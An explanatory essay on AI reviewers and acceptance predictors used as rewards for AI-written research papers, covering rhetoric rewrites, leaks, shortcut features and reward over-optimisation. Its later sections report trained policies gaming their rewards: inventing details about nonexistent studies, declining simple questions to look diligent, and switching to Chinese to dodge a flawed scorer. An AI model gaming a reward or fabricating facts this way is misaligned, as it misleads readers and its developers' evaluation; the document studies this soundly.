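Baumann and colleagues had language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers without any new experiments, using each paper's source files and an AI review of it. Across 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale of 1 to 10, and the increase was significant in nearly all of them. GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which fits other evidence that models prefer text from their own family.

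Some of the rewrites added interpretations that the original experiments didn't support, so the AI reviewers may have rewarded unsupported claims as well as style. The rewriting experiment also can't distinguish a preference for a particular style from a preference for any text a language model has rewritten. No human reviewers scored the new versions, so it is unclear whether people would also have given them higher scores.

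Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, dealt with the second problem by rewriting each paper in opposite directions. They took 120 ICLR 2026 submissions, spread evenly across six ranges of human ratings, and had two models rewrite each one along six dimensions of rhetoric. For example, one version claimed novelty more assertively and another more cautiously. Including the originals and versions that combined all six dimensions, there were 4,200 manuscripts. Five models then acted as reviewers, each with a standard prompt and a strict one. One reviewer, GPT-5.5, was also one of the two rewriters.

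Let *P* be the average change in score for one direction and *N* the change for the opposite direction. If the two rewrites are equally strong, the effect of the direction and the effect of rewriting as such are

$$\text{direction}=\frac{P-N}{2}, \qquad \text{rewriting}=\frac{P+N}{2}$$

The last two columns of the table apply these formulas to the published averages.

| Dimension and directions | *P* | *N* | Direction | Rewriting |
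|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: more or less emphasis on comparisons | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Novelty: assertive or cautious | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Scope: broad or narrow | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.21 | −0.08 |
| Contributions: listed prominently or woven into the text | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Technical language: formal or plain | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Vocabulary and syntax: complex or simple | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

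Complex wording made almost no difference to scores. Scores rose slightly whether the rewriter made the contributions more or less prominent, so most of that gain came from the rewriting itself. If only the more prominent version had been tested, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of prominence.

The three dimensions with large effects all concern how strongly a paper presents its case. Readers can infer from a confident claim how good the authors think their evidence is, so these dimensions aren't purely stylistic. Li and colleagues told the rewriters to stay within what the evidence supported but didn't require every sentence to keep its exact meaning, so some versions may have made slightly different scientific claims.

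How a paper described its novelty and evidence affected the AI reviewers' scores for contribution and soundness more than their scores for presentation. A model's soundness score can therefore partly measure how confidently the paper is written.

A strict prompt required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewing model not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered the average rating from 6.3 to 4.9 but did not consistently reduce the effects of rewriting. The gap between the two evidence versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points.

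The effects also varied a lot between models. Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its ratings by about 0.2 points on average when a paper had been rewritten along a single dimension. When the rewriters changed all six dimensions at once, papers rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.38 points and those rewritten by GPT-5.5 gained only 0.03. The average of these two gains is less than half the gain that Baumann and colleagues measured. The rewriter in Baumann and colleagues' study had seen an AI review, but that may not explain the difference, because Li and colleagues found that giving the rewriter a review worked no better than rewriting a second time.

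Papers with low original scores tended to score higher after rewriting, and those with high original scores tended to score lower. Much of this is probably regression to the mean. In most cases a model reviewed each version only once, and a paper that scored badly through bad luck will usually score higher the next time. A developer who rewrites only the lowest-scoring papers and then scores them again would see an improvement even if the rewriting did nothing.

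### When polish becomes cheap

In the past, good prose took effort and skill, so it could indicate a careful author. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found signs that this has changed. They measured the complexity of writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, whose standard formula is

$$206.835-1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}-84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

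The researchers treated longer sentences and longer words, which lower the readability score, as more complex writing. They checked which of more than 260,000 preprints written since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication among manuscripts with no detected help from a language model, but with a worse chance among those with signs of such help. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. It also appeared for promotional language.

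Kusumegi and colleagues cite *Writing Matters* to support a link between complex writing and quality, but its experiment suggests that simpler writing helps. Editors made introductions slightly easier to read, and economists' ratings rose. Both findings can be true. Strong authors may choose difficult subjects that need longer words, so good papers would tend to have more complex writing even if any given paper would do better in plainer prose.

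Economists call a marker like this a costly signal. Suppose polished writing raises an author's expected reward by *B*, and costs a strong researcher $c_s$ and a weak one $c_w$ in time and effort. Polish separates the two groups as long as

$$c_s < B < c_w$$

because only the strong researcher finds it worthwhile. Once a language model pushes both costs below *B*, everyone can afford polish and it no longer distinguishes anyone. The fall in cost has been dramatic. The editors in New Zealand needed six hours per paper, while each automated rewrite by Baumann and colleagues cost about $0.25.

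Cheapness alone would make the signal worthless, but it would not reverse it. The following example assumes that 30% of papers are strong.

| Situation | Strong papers with polish | Weak papers with polish | Chance that a polished paper is strong | Chance that an unpolished paper is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish is costly | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |
| Polish is cheap and everyone uses it equally | 95% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
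| Polish is cheap and weak authors use it more | 80% | 95% | 27% | 63% |

A reversal requires researchers with weak papers to use the tool more than those with strong ones. This may have happened in the preprints. Among manuscripts with signs of language model use, the most complex may be those in which the model wrote the most, and authors with little to say may have relied on it most. Kusumegi and colleagues can't establish the cause, and they detected language model use from abstracts alone. Their data also end in mid-2024, so they provide little evidence about newer models.

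*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence that who writes a paper matters more than whether they use AI. The study examined 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science*. After ChatGPT's release, editors rejected 70% of manuscripts with mostly AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 44% of those with little or no AI writing. Among submissions by the same author, AI use no longer made a significant difference, but editors still rejected fewer of the more readable papers, so complex writing was not an advantage at this journal. AI-written text was generally harder to read.

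AI writing is not always a sign of weak work. Northwestern University describes a study of grant proposals in which NIH-funded projects whose proposals had stronger signs of AI writing produced more papers, though not more highly cited ones.

An AI system can polish a paper about as easily whether the research is good or bad. A reward model trained on older reviews can still learn to treat polish as a sign of quality, because it used to be one. Yu and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model mostly on papers written before language models were common, using only the abstracts, where polish is easiest to add.

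### How much of the reward for good writing is deserved

Clear writing deserves some reward. A result is worth more if other people can understand and use it, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to score clarity partly for that reason. Clear writing can also expose mistakes that a confusing paper would hide, so a developer who gave no reward for it could end up with papers that nobody can check. Feld and colleagues cite an experiment by Freeling and colleagues in which undergraduates understood better-written abstracts more fully and were more confident in their understanding. That fits the suggestion that clear papers make reviewers more confident.

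The existing experiments differ in how well they isolate the undeserved part of a score gain. Eriksson's equation contained no useful information, so any gain from it was undeserved. Editing a whole paper improves both its clarity and its appearance, and the total effect on the score doesn't show how much each contributed. Correlations between writing quality and scores are even weaker evidence, because careful researchers may both write better and do better research.

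A better design would vary the research and the writing separately. Researchers could take a sound paper, make a second version with a serious planted error, and prepare a clear and an unclear text of each. If $S$ is the average score, the important quantity is

$$D=\left(S_{\text{sound, clear}}-S_{\text{sound, unclear}}\right)-\left(S_{\text{flawed, clear}}-S_{\text{flawed, unclear}}\right)$$

Suppose clear writing raises the sound paper's score from 6.0 to 6.5. If it also raises the flawed paper's score from 4.0 to 4.5, *D* is zero and clarity hasn't helped reviewers tell the two apart. If it instead lowers the flawed paper's score by one point because reviewers now notice the error, *D* is 1.5. Even when *D* is zero, some of the half-point may be a fair reward for saving readers time. Researchers could measure that benefit by asking readers questions about the methods and results, or by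 timing how long they take to answer.

Such an experiment would need roughly 2,100 ratings for an 80% chance of detecting a *D* of 0.2. The estimate from Feld and colleagues had a standard error of 0.095 standard deviations with 300 ratings, and splitting the same number of ratings between sound and flawed papers would double the standard error for *D* to about 0.19. Collecting 2,100 ratings would be a lot to ask of human experts but easy with language models, since Li and colleagues collected more than 42,000 AI reviews.

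Claims about novelty and scope should be compared with the evidence in the paper. Experts who know the results could first judge which version of the paper describes them most accurately, and reviewers could then score each version without seeing that judgement. A higher score for the bolder version would be deserved where the evidence supports its claims, but not where the cautious version is more accurate.

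## What models learn when they predict acceptance from the paper

An acceptance predictor learns from past decisions, which record whether each paper was accepted but not why. The model can therefore use anything in the file that separates accepted papers from rejected ones, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the research.

### Early predictors

Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, released the first public dataset of peer reviews for research, with about 14,700 papers. They trained simple classifiers on the words of the abstract and 22 hand-made features, such as the length of the title and the number of equations. On ICLR 2017 papers, the best classifier was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for rejecting every paper. Its most useful feature was whether the paper had an appendix. These results are very rough, because the test set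 had only about 5% of the 427 papers, so the classifier's lead over rejecting every paper comes to one or two papers.

The classifiers could not assess the research itself, so Kang and colleagues suggested that the features that helped predict acceptance either correlate with strong papers or bias reviewers' judgements. The features' correlation with acceptance can't show which explanation is correct.

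Computer vision conferences don't publish the papers they reject, so Huang (2018), in *Deep Paper Gestalt*, used workshop papers as a substitute. Huang shrank the first eight pages of each paper into one image of 224 by 224 pixels, far too small to read, and trained a classifier on these images. It told conference papers from workshop papers with 92% accuracy, compared with 80% for labeling every paper a conference paper. An unfilled last page or a first page without a figure counted against a paper.

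Huang had to erase the header on each first page before training. Conference and workshop papers had different headers, so leaving them in gave 100% accuracy.

### Learning from anonymised papers

*PaperScorer*, from October 2026, describes a much larger, more careful attempt. Its ICLR dataset has 24,888 papers from 2020 to 2026, excluding 2024. A second dataset has 83,656 machine learning papers from the preprint server arXiv. Half the papers in each dataset were accepted, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy on average. The researchers removed author names, acknowledgements, page headers, links to code, and everything from the reference list onwards.

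The arXiv labels are less reliable. arXiv doesn't record conference rejections, so the researchers counted a paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in the proceedings. Some of these papers may never have been submitted.

The researchers fine-tuned open models with 7 billion parameters to answer "Accept" or "Reject". The score for a paper is the probability the model gives to the first answer, as a share of both:

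$$p_{\text{accept}}=\frac{P(\text{Accept})}{P(\text{Accept})+P(\text{Reject})}$$

One version read the extracted text, without figures. The other saw an image of every page.

| Predictor | Accuracy on ICLR papers | Accuracy on arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| Regression on simple counts | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Best general-purpose model | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Fine-tuned model, text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
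| Fine-tuned model, page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

A reward model's ranking of papers matters more than its threshold for acceptance. In pairs of one accepted and one rejected ICLR paper, the fine-tuned image model scored the accepted paper higher 73.6% of the time. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no training on decisions, did so 71.1% of the time. The agent predicted only 61.2% of decisions correctly because it rejected nearly three quarters of the papers. The fine-tuned model is therefore only slightly better than the agent as a source of rewards on ICLR papers.

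The regression used about 60 features that a short program can count. Length had by far the largest weight. With the other features held constant, an ICLR paper one standard deviation longer (on a logarithmic scale) had 1.6 times the odds of acceptance, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 62%. Papers that mentioned figures more often were also more likely to be accepted, while those with longer sentences were less likely to be. Hedging, confident wording and the word "novel" had almost no weight.

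A model given only these counts beats guessing by 11.1 points, compared with 18.3 for the image model. This doesn't prove that the image model relies on the counts, because a model that assessed the research itself could get many of the same papers right. But adding the counts to the image model's input barely changed its accuracy, and the researchers suggest that it already picks them up from the paper.

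Other results suggest that the model forms a general impression and does little step-by-step reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter version did about as well as the 7-billion one, and reversing the order of the pages lowered performance by only about one point. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, with a reward mainly for the right decision, reached only 55–56% accuracy on ICLR papers. That is weak evidence against reasoning, though, because these models accepted nearly every paper at first, and training didn't correct this.

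### What page images add

The image model beat the text model by 2.3 points on ICLR papers and 3.3 points on arXiv papers, and both differences were statistically significant. To find out how much the image model's accuracy depended on reading the words, the researchers trained another model on a single image with ten pages tiled side by side. The base model could transcribe about 80% of the text from full-size pages but only about 30% from the tiled image. The tiled-image model's accuracy was just 2.2 points lower, at 66.1%, about the same as for the model that read the full text.

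The researchers conjecture that the model judges a paper largely by its overall look, as Huang's classifier did. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because the legible 30% may include titles and headings, which can reveal a good deal about a paper. Blurring all the text while keeping the layout would be a better test.

Coloured text may also help the image model. The ICLR files date from after authors replied to reviewers, and some authors mark their revisions in colour, which is lost when the text is extracted. Colour can't be the whole explanation, because images also helped with the arXiv files, which had no such markings.

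### How accurate a predictor could be

No predictor can be right every time, because a different committee would often have made a different decision. *PaperScorer* estimates the highest possible accuracy from how often the two committees disagreed in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Suppose each paper has its own probability *p* of acceptance, and each committee's decision is an independent draw with that probability. The average of *p* is the acceptance rate, which *PaperScorer* takes to be 26%. Two committees disagree about a paper with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and they disagreed on 23% of papers. Therefore

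$$E[p]=0.26,\qquad E[2p(1-p)]=0.23 \;\Rightarrow\; E[p^2]=0.26-\frac{0.23}{2}=0.145$$

The variance of *p* is then 0.145 − 0.26² ≈ 0.077. The researchers assume that *p* follows a Beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The one with this mean and variance has α ≈ 0.39 and β ≈ 1.10. Under this distribution, many papers are almost certain to be rejected, and *p* varies widely among the rest.

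The best possible predictor would know every paper's *p*. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, it should predict acceptance whenever *p* is above the average of 0.26. Its accuracy would be

$$\tfrac12 P(p>0.26\mid\text{accepted})+\tfrac12 P(p<0.26\mid\text{rejected})\approx 80.2\%$$

The two inputs to the original estimate come from different sets of papers. The 23% disagreement rate includes withdrawn papers, and the acceptance rate for that set was 22.7%, not 26%. Using 22.7% lowers the ceiling to about 79%. *PaperScorer*'s datasets leave out withdrawn papers. Without them, the committees accepted about 26% and disagreed on 26.6%, which gives a ceiling of about 76%. With that ceiling, the image model would have achieved roughly 70% of the possible improvement over guessing on ICLR papers, compared with about 60% under the original estimate.

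All of these estimates assume that ICLR decisions in 2025 and 2026 were as noisy as NeurIPS decisions in 2021. The Beta distribution was also chosen for convenience, and other distributions with the same mean and variance would give somewhat different estimates. The ceiling may be too low because it assumes that the predictor knows nothing about the particular committee. A file revised in response to reviews can contain clues about what those reviewers wanted.

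The accuracy of 77.5% on arXiv papers is above the lowest of these estimates, which is possible because some of the papers were never submitted and so never faced a noisy committee. Many of the accepted papers are also versions uploaded after review, and the review may have improved them.

### Where the predictions fail

The image model is most accurate on the ICLR papers that reviewers rated lowest and highest. It is close to chance on those in the middle, as are the general-purpose models. Some of this error is unavoidable, because whether a paper is accepted is least certain when its *p* is near the threshold. It is still a serious limitation for training a policy, because once a system has stopped writing obviously bad papers, many of its papers will probably fall in this middle range.

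GPT and Gemini reliably recognised only the worst papers, while the fine-tuned model also recognised the best.

The model's confidence is informative. It was at least 70% confident about roughly a third of the ICLR papers, and its predictions were correct for nearly 80% of those. But these figures come from a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. At ICLR's real acceptance rate of about 31%, its predictions of rejection were right 82% of the time and its predictions of acceptance only 47%. If a developer kept only the papers the model predicted would be accepted, more than half of them would be papers that ICLR had rejected.

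Accuracy was also lower on papers from 2026 than on those from 2025. In one comparison, it fell from 70.9% to 66.5% for the image model and from 69.4% to 63.7% for the text model, even though their training data included papers from 2026. Models trained only on earlier years had even lower accuracy on 2026 papers, about 63%.

ICLR's irregular 2026 round probably explains part of the drop. The average ratings of accepted and rejected papers were closer than in any other year in the dataset. *PaperScorer* reports that general-purpose models declined too, which would suggest harder papers or noisier decisions. Its breakdown supports this less clearly, since GPT-5.5 rose from 61% to 65% on ICLR papers and fell only on arXiv papers.

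The image models also did poorly on the dataset they weren't trained on. The one trained on arXiv papers scored 60.7% on ICLR papers, no better than the regression on simple counts. The one trained on ICLR papers scored 64.2% on arXiv papers. In both cases the model identified only about half of the accepted papers, and moving the threshold didn't help. If the models had mainly learned to recognise good research, they should have lost less accuracy, although the unreliable arXiv labels account for some of the loss.

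The image model's accuracy for the AAAI conference is suspiciously high. It was right almost 90% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini were close to chance. Accepted and rejected AAAI papers were equally long, so length doesn't explain the result. The model may have learned what AAAI reviewers like, but accuracy this far above the ceiling could also come from a formatting difference that the researchers failed to remove.

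### Leaks, shortcuts and features that reviewers reward

A leak is information that is in a paper's file only because of the acceptance decision. Conferences add authors' names to accepted papers and leave rejected ones anonymous, so a model can learn that papers with names are accepted. That pattern is useless for judging a new submission, which has no names on it.

*PaperScorer* checked earlier datasets for leaks. In the 2022 data for The AI Scientist, all accepted papers showed their authors' names and almost none of the rejected ones did. In the 2024 data for DeepReview, a model that writes reviews, 78.7% of accepted papers and 41.2% of rejected ones contained leftover LaTeX, the markup in which researchers write papers. On a balanced test, accepting every paper with leftover LaTeX and rejecting the rest would be right 69% of the time, about as often as the best ICLR predictor in *PaperScorer*.

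Leaks can survive careful cleaning. For ICLR 2024, the researchers could get accepted papers only in their final form. They blanked out the names, but the image model still did unusually well, apparently because the introductions of accepted papers started at a different height on the page. They therefore left that year out.

Decisions could also leak to a general-purpose model through its training data. GPT-5.5 recognised many of the test papers, but the ICLR decisions it gave, supposedly from memory, were no more accurate than chance. It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised than on others.

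A shortcut feature differs between good and bad submissions, but changing it wouldn't make a paper better. Other features affect the score because reviewers respond to them.

| Feature | Example | Helps predict decisions on new papers | Raises the reviewers' score if added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Author names that only accepted papers have | No | No |
| Shortcut feature | Length, if strong teams simply have more to report | Yes | No |
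| Feature that reviewers reward | An experiment that answers an obvious objection | Yes | Yes |

A model that predicts acceptance can go wrong by using features that reviewers ignore. It can also copy biases that reviewers share, such as a taste for polished prose, so even a feature that reviewers reward can be bad to optimise.

Shortcut features are hard to identify from past papers. *What do writing features tell us about AI papers?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021) used 74 measures of writing, such as grammar mistakes and sentence length, to tell conference papers from workshop papers. This worked well for some conferences and poorly for others. Zhu and colleagues then estimated the separate effect of each of the most predictive features, and only 10 of 45 had a statistically significant effect. Even those 10 are doubtful, because the method treated the features as independent and, as Zhu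 and colleagues point out, a change in style usually alters several at once.

A shortcut can also stop working. *What Drives Paper Acceptance* found that ICLR papers that were easier to read had a slight advantage up to 2023. In 2024 and 2025, after ChatGPT's release, papers with more difficult wording did better, and this link was stronger than the earlier one. Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite reversal, but the studies divided the papers differently, so both results could be right. In either case, a predictor trained on older papers would get the link between readability and acceptance backwards for newer ones.

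### Length as a reward

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023) report in *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* that accepted papers at ICLR 2022 averaged 24.3 pages, while rejected or withdrawn papers averaged 18.5. This gap has several possible explanations, with different implications for a reward.

If the page counts come from the revised files, some of the extra length may be a result of good reviews, and would therefore leak information about the outcome. Accepted papers had an average of 5.4 uploaded revisions, compared with 3.1 for the others. Authors who receive encouraging reviews have more reason to add the experiments that reviewers ask for, while those with hopeless scores may give up.

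Length may also be a shortcut feature. Suppose half of all submissions are strong, and reviewers accept 60% of strong papers and 20% of weak ones, ignoring length. Strong papers are long 80% of the time because there is more to report, and weak ones 40% of the time. Then

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{long})=\frac{0.8\times0.6+0.4\times0.2}{0.8+0.4}\approx 47\%$$

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{short})=\frac{0.2\times0.6+0.6\times0.2}{0.2+0.6}=30\%$$

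A predictor that uses only a paper's length gives useful forecasts of acceptance here. Relying on length does no harm if the predictor is used only to guess which papers will get in. For example, in *PaperScorer*, ranking literature search results partly by predicted acceptance put more of the right papers in the top ten and didn't change any paper.

A policy can change its papers. If it pads a short, weak paper, the predicted chance of acceptance rises from 30% to 47%, while the real chance stays at 20%. In the notation of causal inference, where *do* means changing one thing and leaving everything else alone,

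$$P(\text{accept}\mid do(\text{long}))-P(\text{accept}\mid do(\text{short}))=0$$

even though the corresponding difference in past data is 17 points. If every author pads, the forecasts become useless too, just as polish stops being informative once it is cheap.

Finally, reviewers may actually reward some kinds of length. Reviewers for ACL 2017, a conference on language processing, gave papers a separate score for substance, meaning the amount of work rather than its quality. In the reviews collected by Kang and colleagues, this score had a correlation of 0.59 with the overall recommendation, compared with 0.01 for soundness. The sample was only 275 volunteered reviews, and at ICLR soundness matters much more. But if reviewers reward the amount of work, extra experiments could raise the score while padding would not, even though both increase the word count.

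### What an intervention test would need

To find out whether a predictor responds to a feature as reviewers do, researchers have to change that feature deliberately and compare the two responses. *PaperScorer* describes the predictor's half of such a test, using 30 accepted ICLR 2026 papers that had low presentation scores and that the text model considered borderline. An AI agent edited one section at a time without changing any numbers. Edits to the experiments and discussion sections raised the predicted chance of acceptance the most, by 5 to 6 percentage points, and edits to the introduction and background raised it by about 4.

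These gains are difficult to interpret. The analysis used the largest change across four rounds of editing. If edits moved the prediction up or down at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, the largest of four independent changes would still average about +5. *PaperScorer* is also inconsistent about whether the agent saw the predictions while it worked, so the gains could reflect either deliberate optimisation or ordinary editing. Most importantly, no human reviewers scored the edited papers.

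A full test of length would start from the files that authors originally submitted, before any reviewer had influenced them. Each paper would need several versions:

- the original
- one of the same length with the wording changed, to measure the effect of rewriting as such
- one padded with repetition and longer explanations
- one with additional experiments that the researchers had actually run

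Someone who knows the work would have to check that the first three report the same research. Different reviewers would then score each version without knowing about the others, and the predictor would score all of them. For the padded version, the important quantity is

$$G=\Delta_{\text{predictor}}-\Delta_{\text{reviewers}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the gain in score over the reworded version, in standard deviations. If *G* is well above zero, the predictor rewards padding more than reviewers do. If both gains are large and *G* is near zero, the predictor has accurately learned a preference that reviewers shouldn't have. For the version with extra experiments, a gain from reviewers isn't enough to prove that the research improved, so experts would also have to judge whether the experiments were worth running.

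If human reviewers were as noisy as in the editing experiment by Feld and colleagues, a test would need roughly 530 ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations from padding. Running the predictor takes little compute, so a developer could first try hundreds of changes on it and then test on reviewers only those that raise its score the most.

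## What optimisation does to random error and to shared bias

The score of a paper *i* can be split into three parts:

$$s_i = q_i + b_i + e_i$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of the research, $b_i$ is the shared bias for or against the paper, and $e_i$ is the random error. Reviewers' scores alone can't separate $q_i$ from $b_i$, because both affect all reviewers' scores in the same way. But $q_i$ and $b_i$ respond very differently when a system optimises the score.

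### Keeping the best of many papers

Suppose a system writes *n* papers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances $V_q$, $V_b$ and $V_e$ that add up to *V*, the best score is on average $m_n$ standard deviations above the mean. For 100 papers, $m_n$ is about 2.5. Each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, a rule that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for the case of a quality term plus noise. Quality therefore rises by $m_n\sqrt{V}\times V_q/V$, or, in standard deviations of quality,

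$$\text{gain in quality} = m_n\sqrt{\frac{V_q}{V}}$$

The following illustration sets $(V_q+V_b)/V$ to 0.575, the correlation that Beygelzimer and colleagues measured between two committees' mean scores. It also assumes that half of what reviewers agree on is bias, a share that nobody has measured.

| Papers written | Lead in score | Gain in what reviewers agree on | Gain in quality if half of that is bias |
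|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.17 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.90 | 1.34 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.46 | 1.74 |

Each column is in standard deviations of the quantity it describes. Papers from one system would probably vary less than conference submissions do. If their quality and bias varied half as much and reviewers were equally noisy, the highest-scoring of 100 papers would be only about 0.45 of the original standard deviations above average in quality, instead of 1.34.

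In a single round of selection, bias reduces the gain no more than random error with the same variance. In the example, removing all the random error would raise the gain for 100 papers from 1.34 to 1.77, while removing all the bias would raise it only to 1.59, because the bias is smaller. A developer can reduce random error by buying more reviews, but this cannot raise the gain above 1.77 because the bias would remain.

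Quality always rises with *n* in this model. If bias and quality instead have a covariance *C*, the gain in quality is proportional to $V_q + C$, so selection makes research worse only when *C* is negative and larger in size than $V_q$. That seems unlikely among ordinary submissions, where careful researchers probably also write well. It is easier to imagine among papers from a system that has learned to write well instead of doing careful research.

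### Training on the score

Reinforcement learning changes the policy in whatever direction raises the average score. That direction is the sum of three gradients:

$$\nabla E[s] = \nabla E[q] + \nabla E[b] + \nabla E[e]$$

If random error averages zero for every paper the policy could write, the last term is zero. Random error still makes each update less accurate, so training needs more papers, very roughly $1/R$ times as many when the scores have reliability *R*. That is 1.7 times as many at a reliability of 0.575, or 3.2 times with a single reviewer at 0.31. Writing more papers doesn't shrink the bias term.

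Training can also take a system much further from where it started than best-of-*n* selection can, because selection can't make any paper more than *n* times as likely as before. Training takes many small steps, each starting where the last one ended, so the policy may eventually routinely write papers that the original system would almost never have produced. A reward model trained on ICLR submissions has no examples like these in its training data, so its accuracy on those submissions is a poor guide to how well it scores the new papers.

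### Effort goes where the score is cheapest

The economists Holmström and Milgrom studied a version of this problem in 1991. They showed that when a job has several parts and pay depends on the measurable ones, workers shift effort towards those and away from the rest. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the result to AI training.

A small example shows how this can lower quality while the score rises. Suppose a system has a fixed budget of computation and spends a share *x* on experiments and the rest on writing. Both have diminishing returns. Experiments matter more for quality, but reviewers notice the writing more:

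$$Q = 2\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{1-x}, \qquad S=\sqrt{x}+2\sqrt{1-x}$$

| Share spent on experiments | Quality *Q* | Score *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.24 | 1.79 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 20% | 1.79 | 2.24 |

Quality is highest at 80% and the score at 20%. A policy that starts with an even split and learns to maximise the score gains about 5% in score and loses about 16% in quality. Adding random error to *S* would not change which split gives the highest average score, because the error averages zero at every split. That split depends only on the relative weight reviewers give the two activities.

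The loss depends on the budget being fixed. A developer who gave the system 56% more computation would restore quality to 2.24, even with the bad split. Some improvements to writing also take almost no effort, so they divert little from the substantive work. The argument is strongest where that work takes a lot of effort, as with repeating an experiment or checking a proof.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

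Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of answers using its scores, which they called "gold", and trained smaller reward models on the labels. As they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the gold score first rose and then fell.

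They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio between the new policy's probability of an answer and the original's. If *d* is its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model of any size was barely better than guessing.

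Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise the rule for selection implies that quality keeps rising with the score. Either extreme errors were more common than in a normal distribution, or the errors depended on features of the answers. The same curve appears in preference training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, and correcting the training objective for length did not eliminate it.

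In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies from two model families against reward models from the same two families. They defined quality as the average score of two larger reward models. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the rise in reward was not matched by gains in quality, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. Quality levelled off but hardly fell, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

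The policies learned different behaviour depending on the reward model, and neither reward model checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident, specific answers, and policies trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97–100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on it left 67% or 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

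Both reward models also neither penalised nor rewarded answers that went along with a user's mistake, and such answers did not become more common during training. By analogy, a fault that reviewers merely overlook might persist in AI-generated papers without becoming more common. The two-activity example gives a reason to doubt this, because avoiding the fault may take effort that the policy could use to raise its score.

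Wang and colleagues also compared training with selection. In one pairing, formatting such as bullet points accounted for none of the reward not backed by quality after 100 training steps, and for 35% of it after 600. Keeping the best of up to 256 answers had no such effect, because selection only chooses among answers the system already writes. They measured quality with a pair of reward models, so any bias that pair shares with the smaller reward models would have counted as quality.

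Better reward models haven't solved the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality ones and found biases related to length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular models.

### Random errors and errors that a policy can trigger

The cleanest evidence on the two kinds of error comes from mathematics and programming, where researchers know the right answers and can corrupt the reward deliberately. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed rewards of 0 or 1 with random mistakes. A scorer's usefulness then comes down to one number:

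$$J = 1-P(\text{reject}\mid\text{good})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{bad})$$

A perfect scorer has a *J* of 1 and a coin toss has a *J* of 0. In their model, a policy trained with any positive *J* eventually gets everything right, though more slowly when *J* is small. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets steadily worse. Their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model writing Python programs showed the predicted switch from improvement to decline at zero.

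Treating the second NeurIPS committee's decisions in 2021 as correct and the first committee as the scorer gives a rough estimate of *J* for peer review. The first committee rejected about 50.6% of the papers that the second accepted, and accepted about 14.9% of those that the second rejected, so *J* is about 0.35. A policy rewarded by the first committee would then initially learn to satisfy the second about a third as fast as if the second had scored its papers directly. It would also learn any bias that the two committees share.

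In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random scoring errors with systematic ones. They trained models on decimal arithmetic, where a correct scorer raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. Randomly rejecting half of the correct answers, or accepting a fifth of the wrong ones, mostly delayed learning. So did the systematic error of rejecting every correct answer in English, because the models found ways around it, including one that learned to answer in Chinese.

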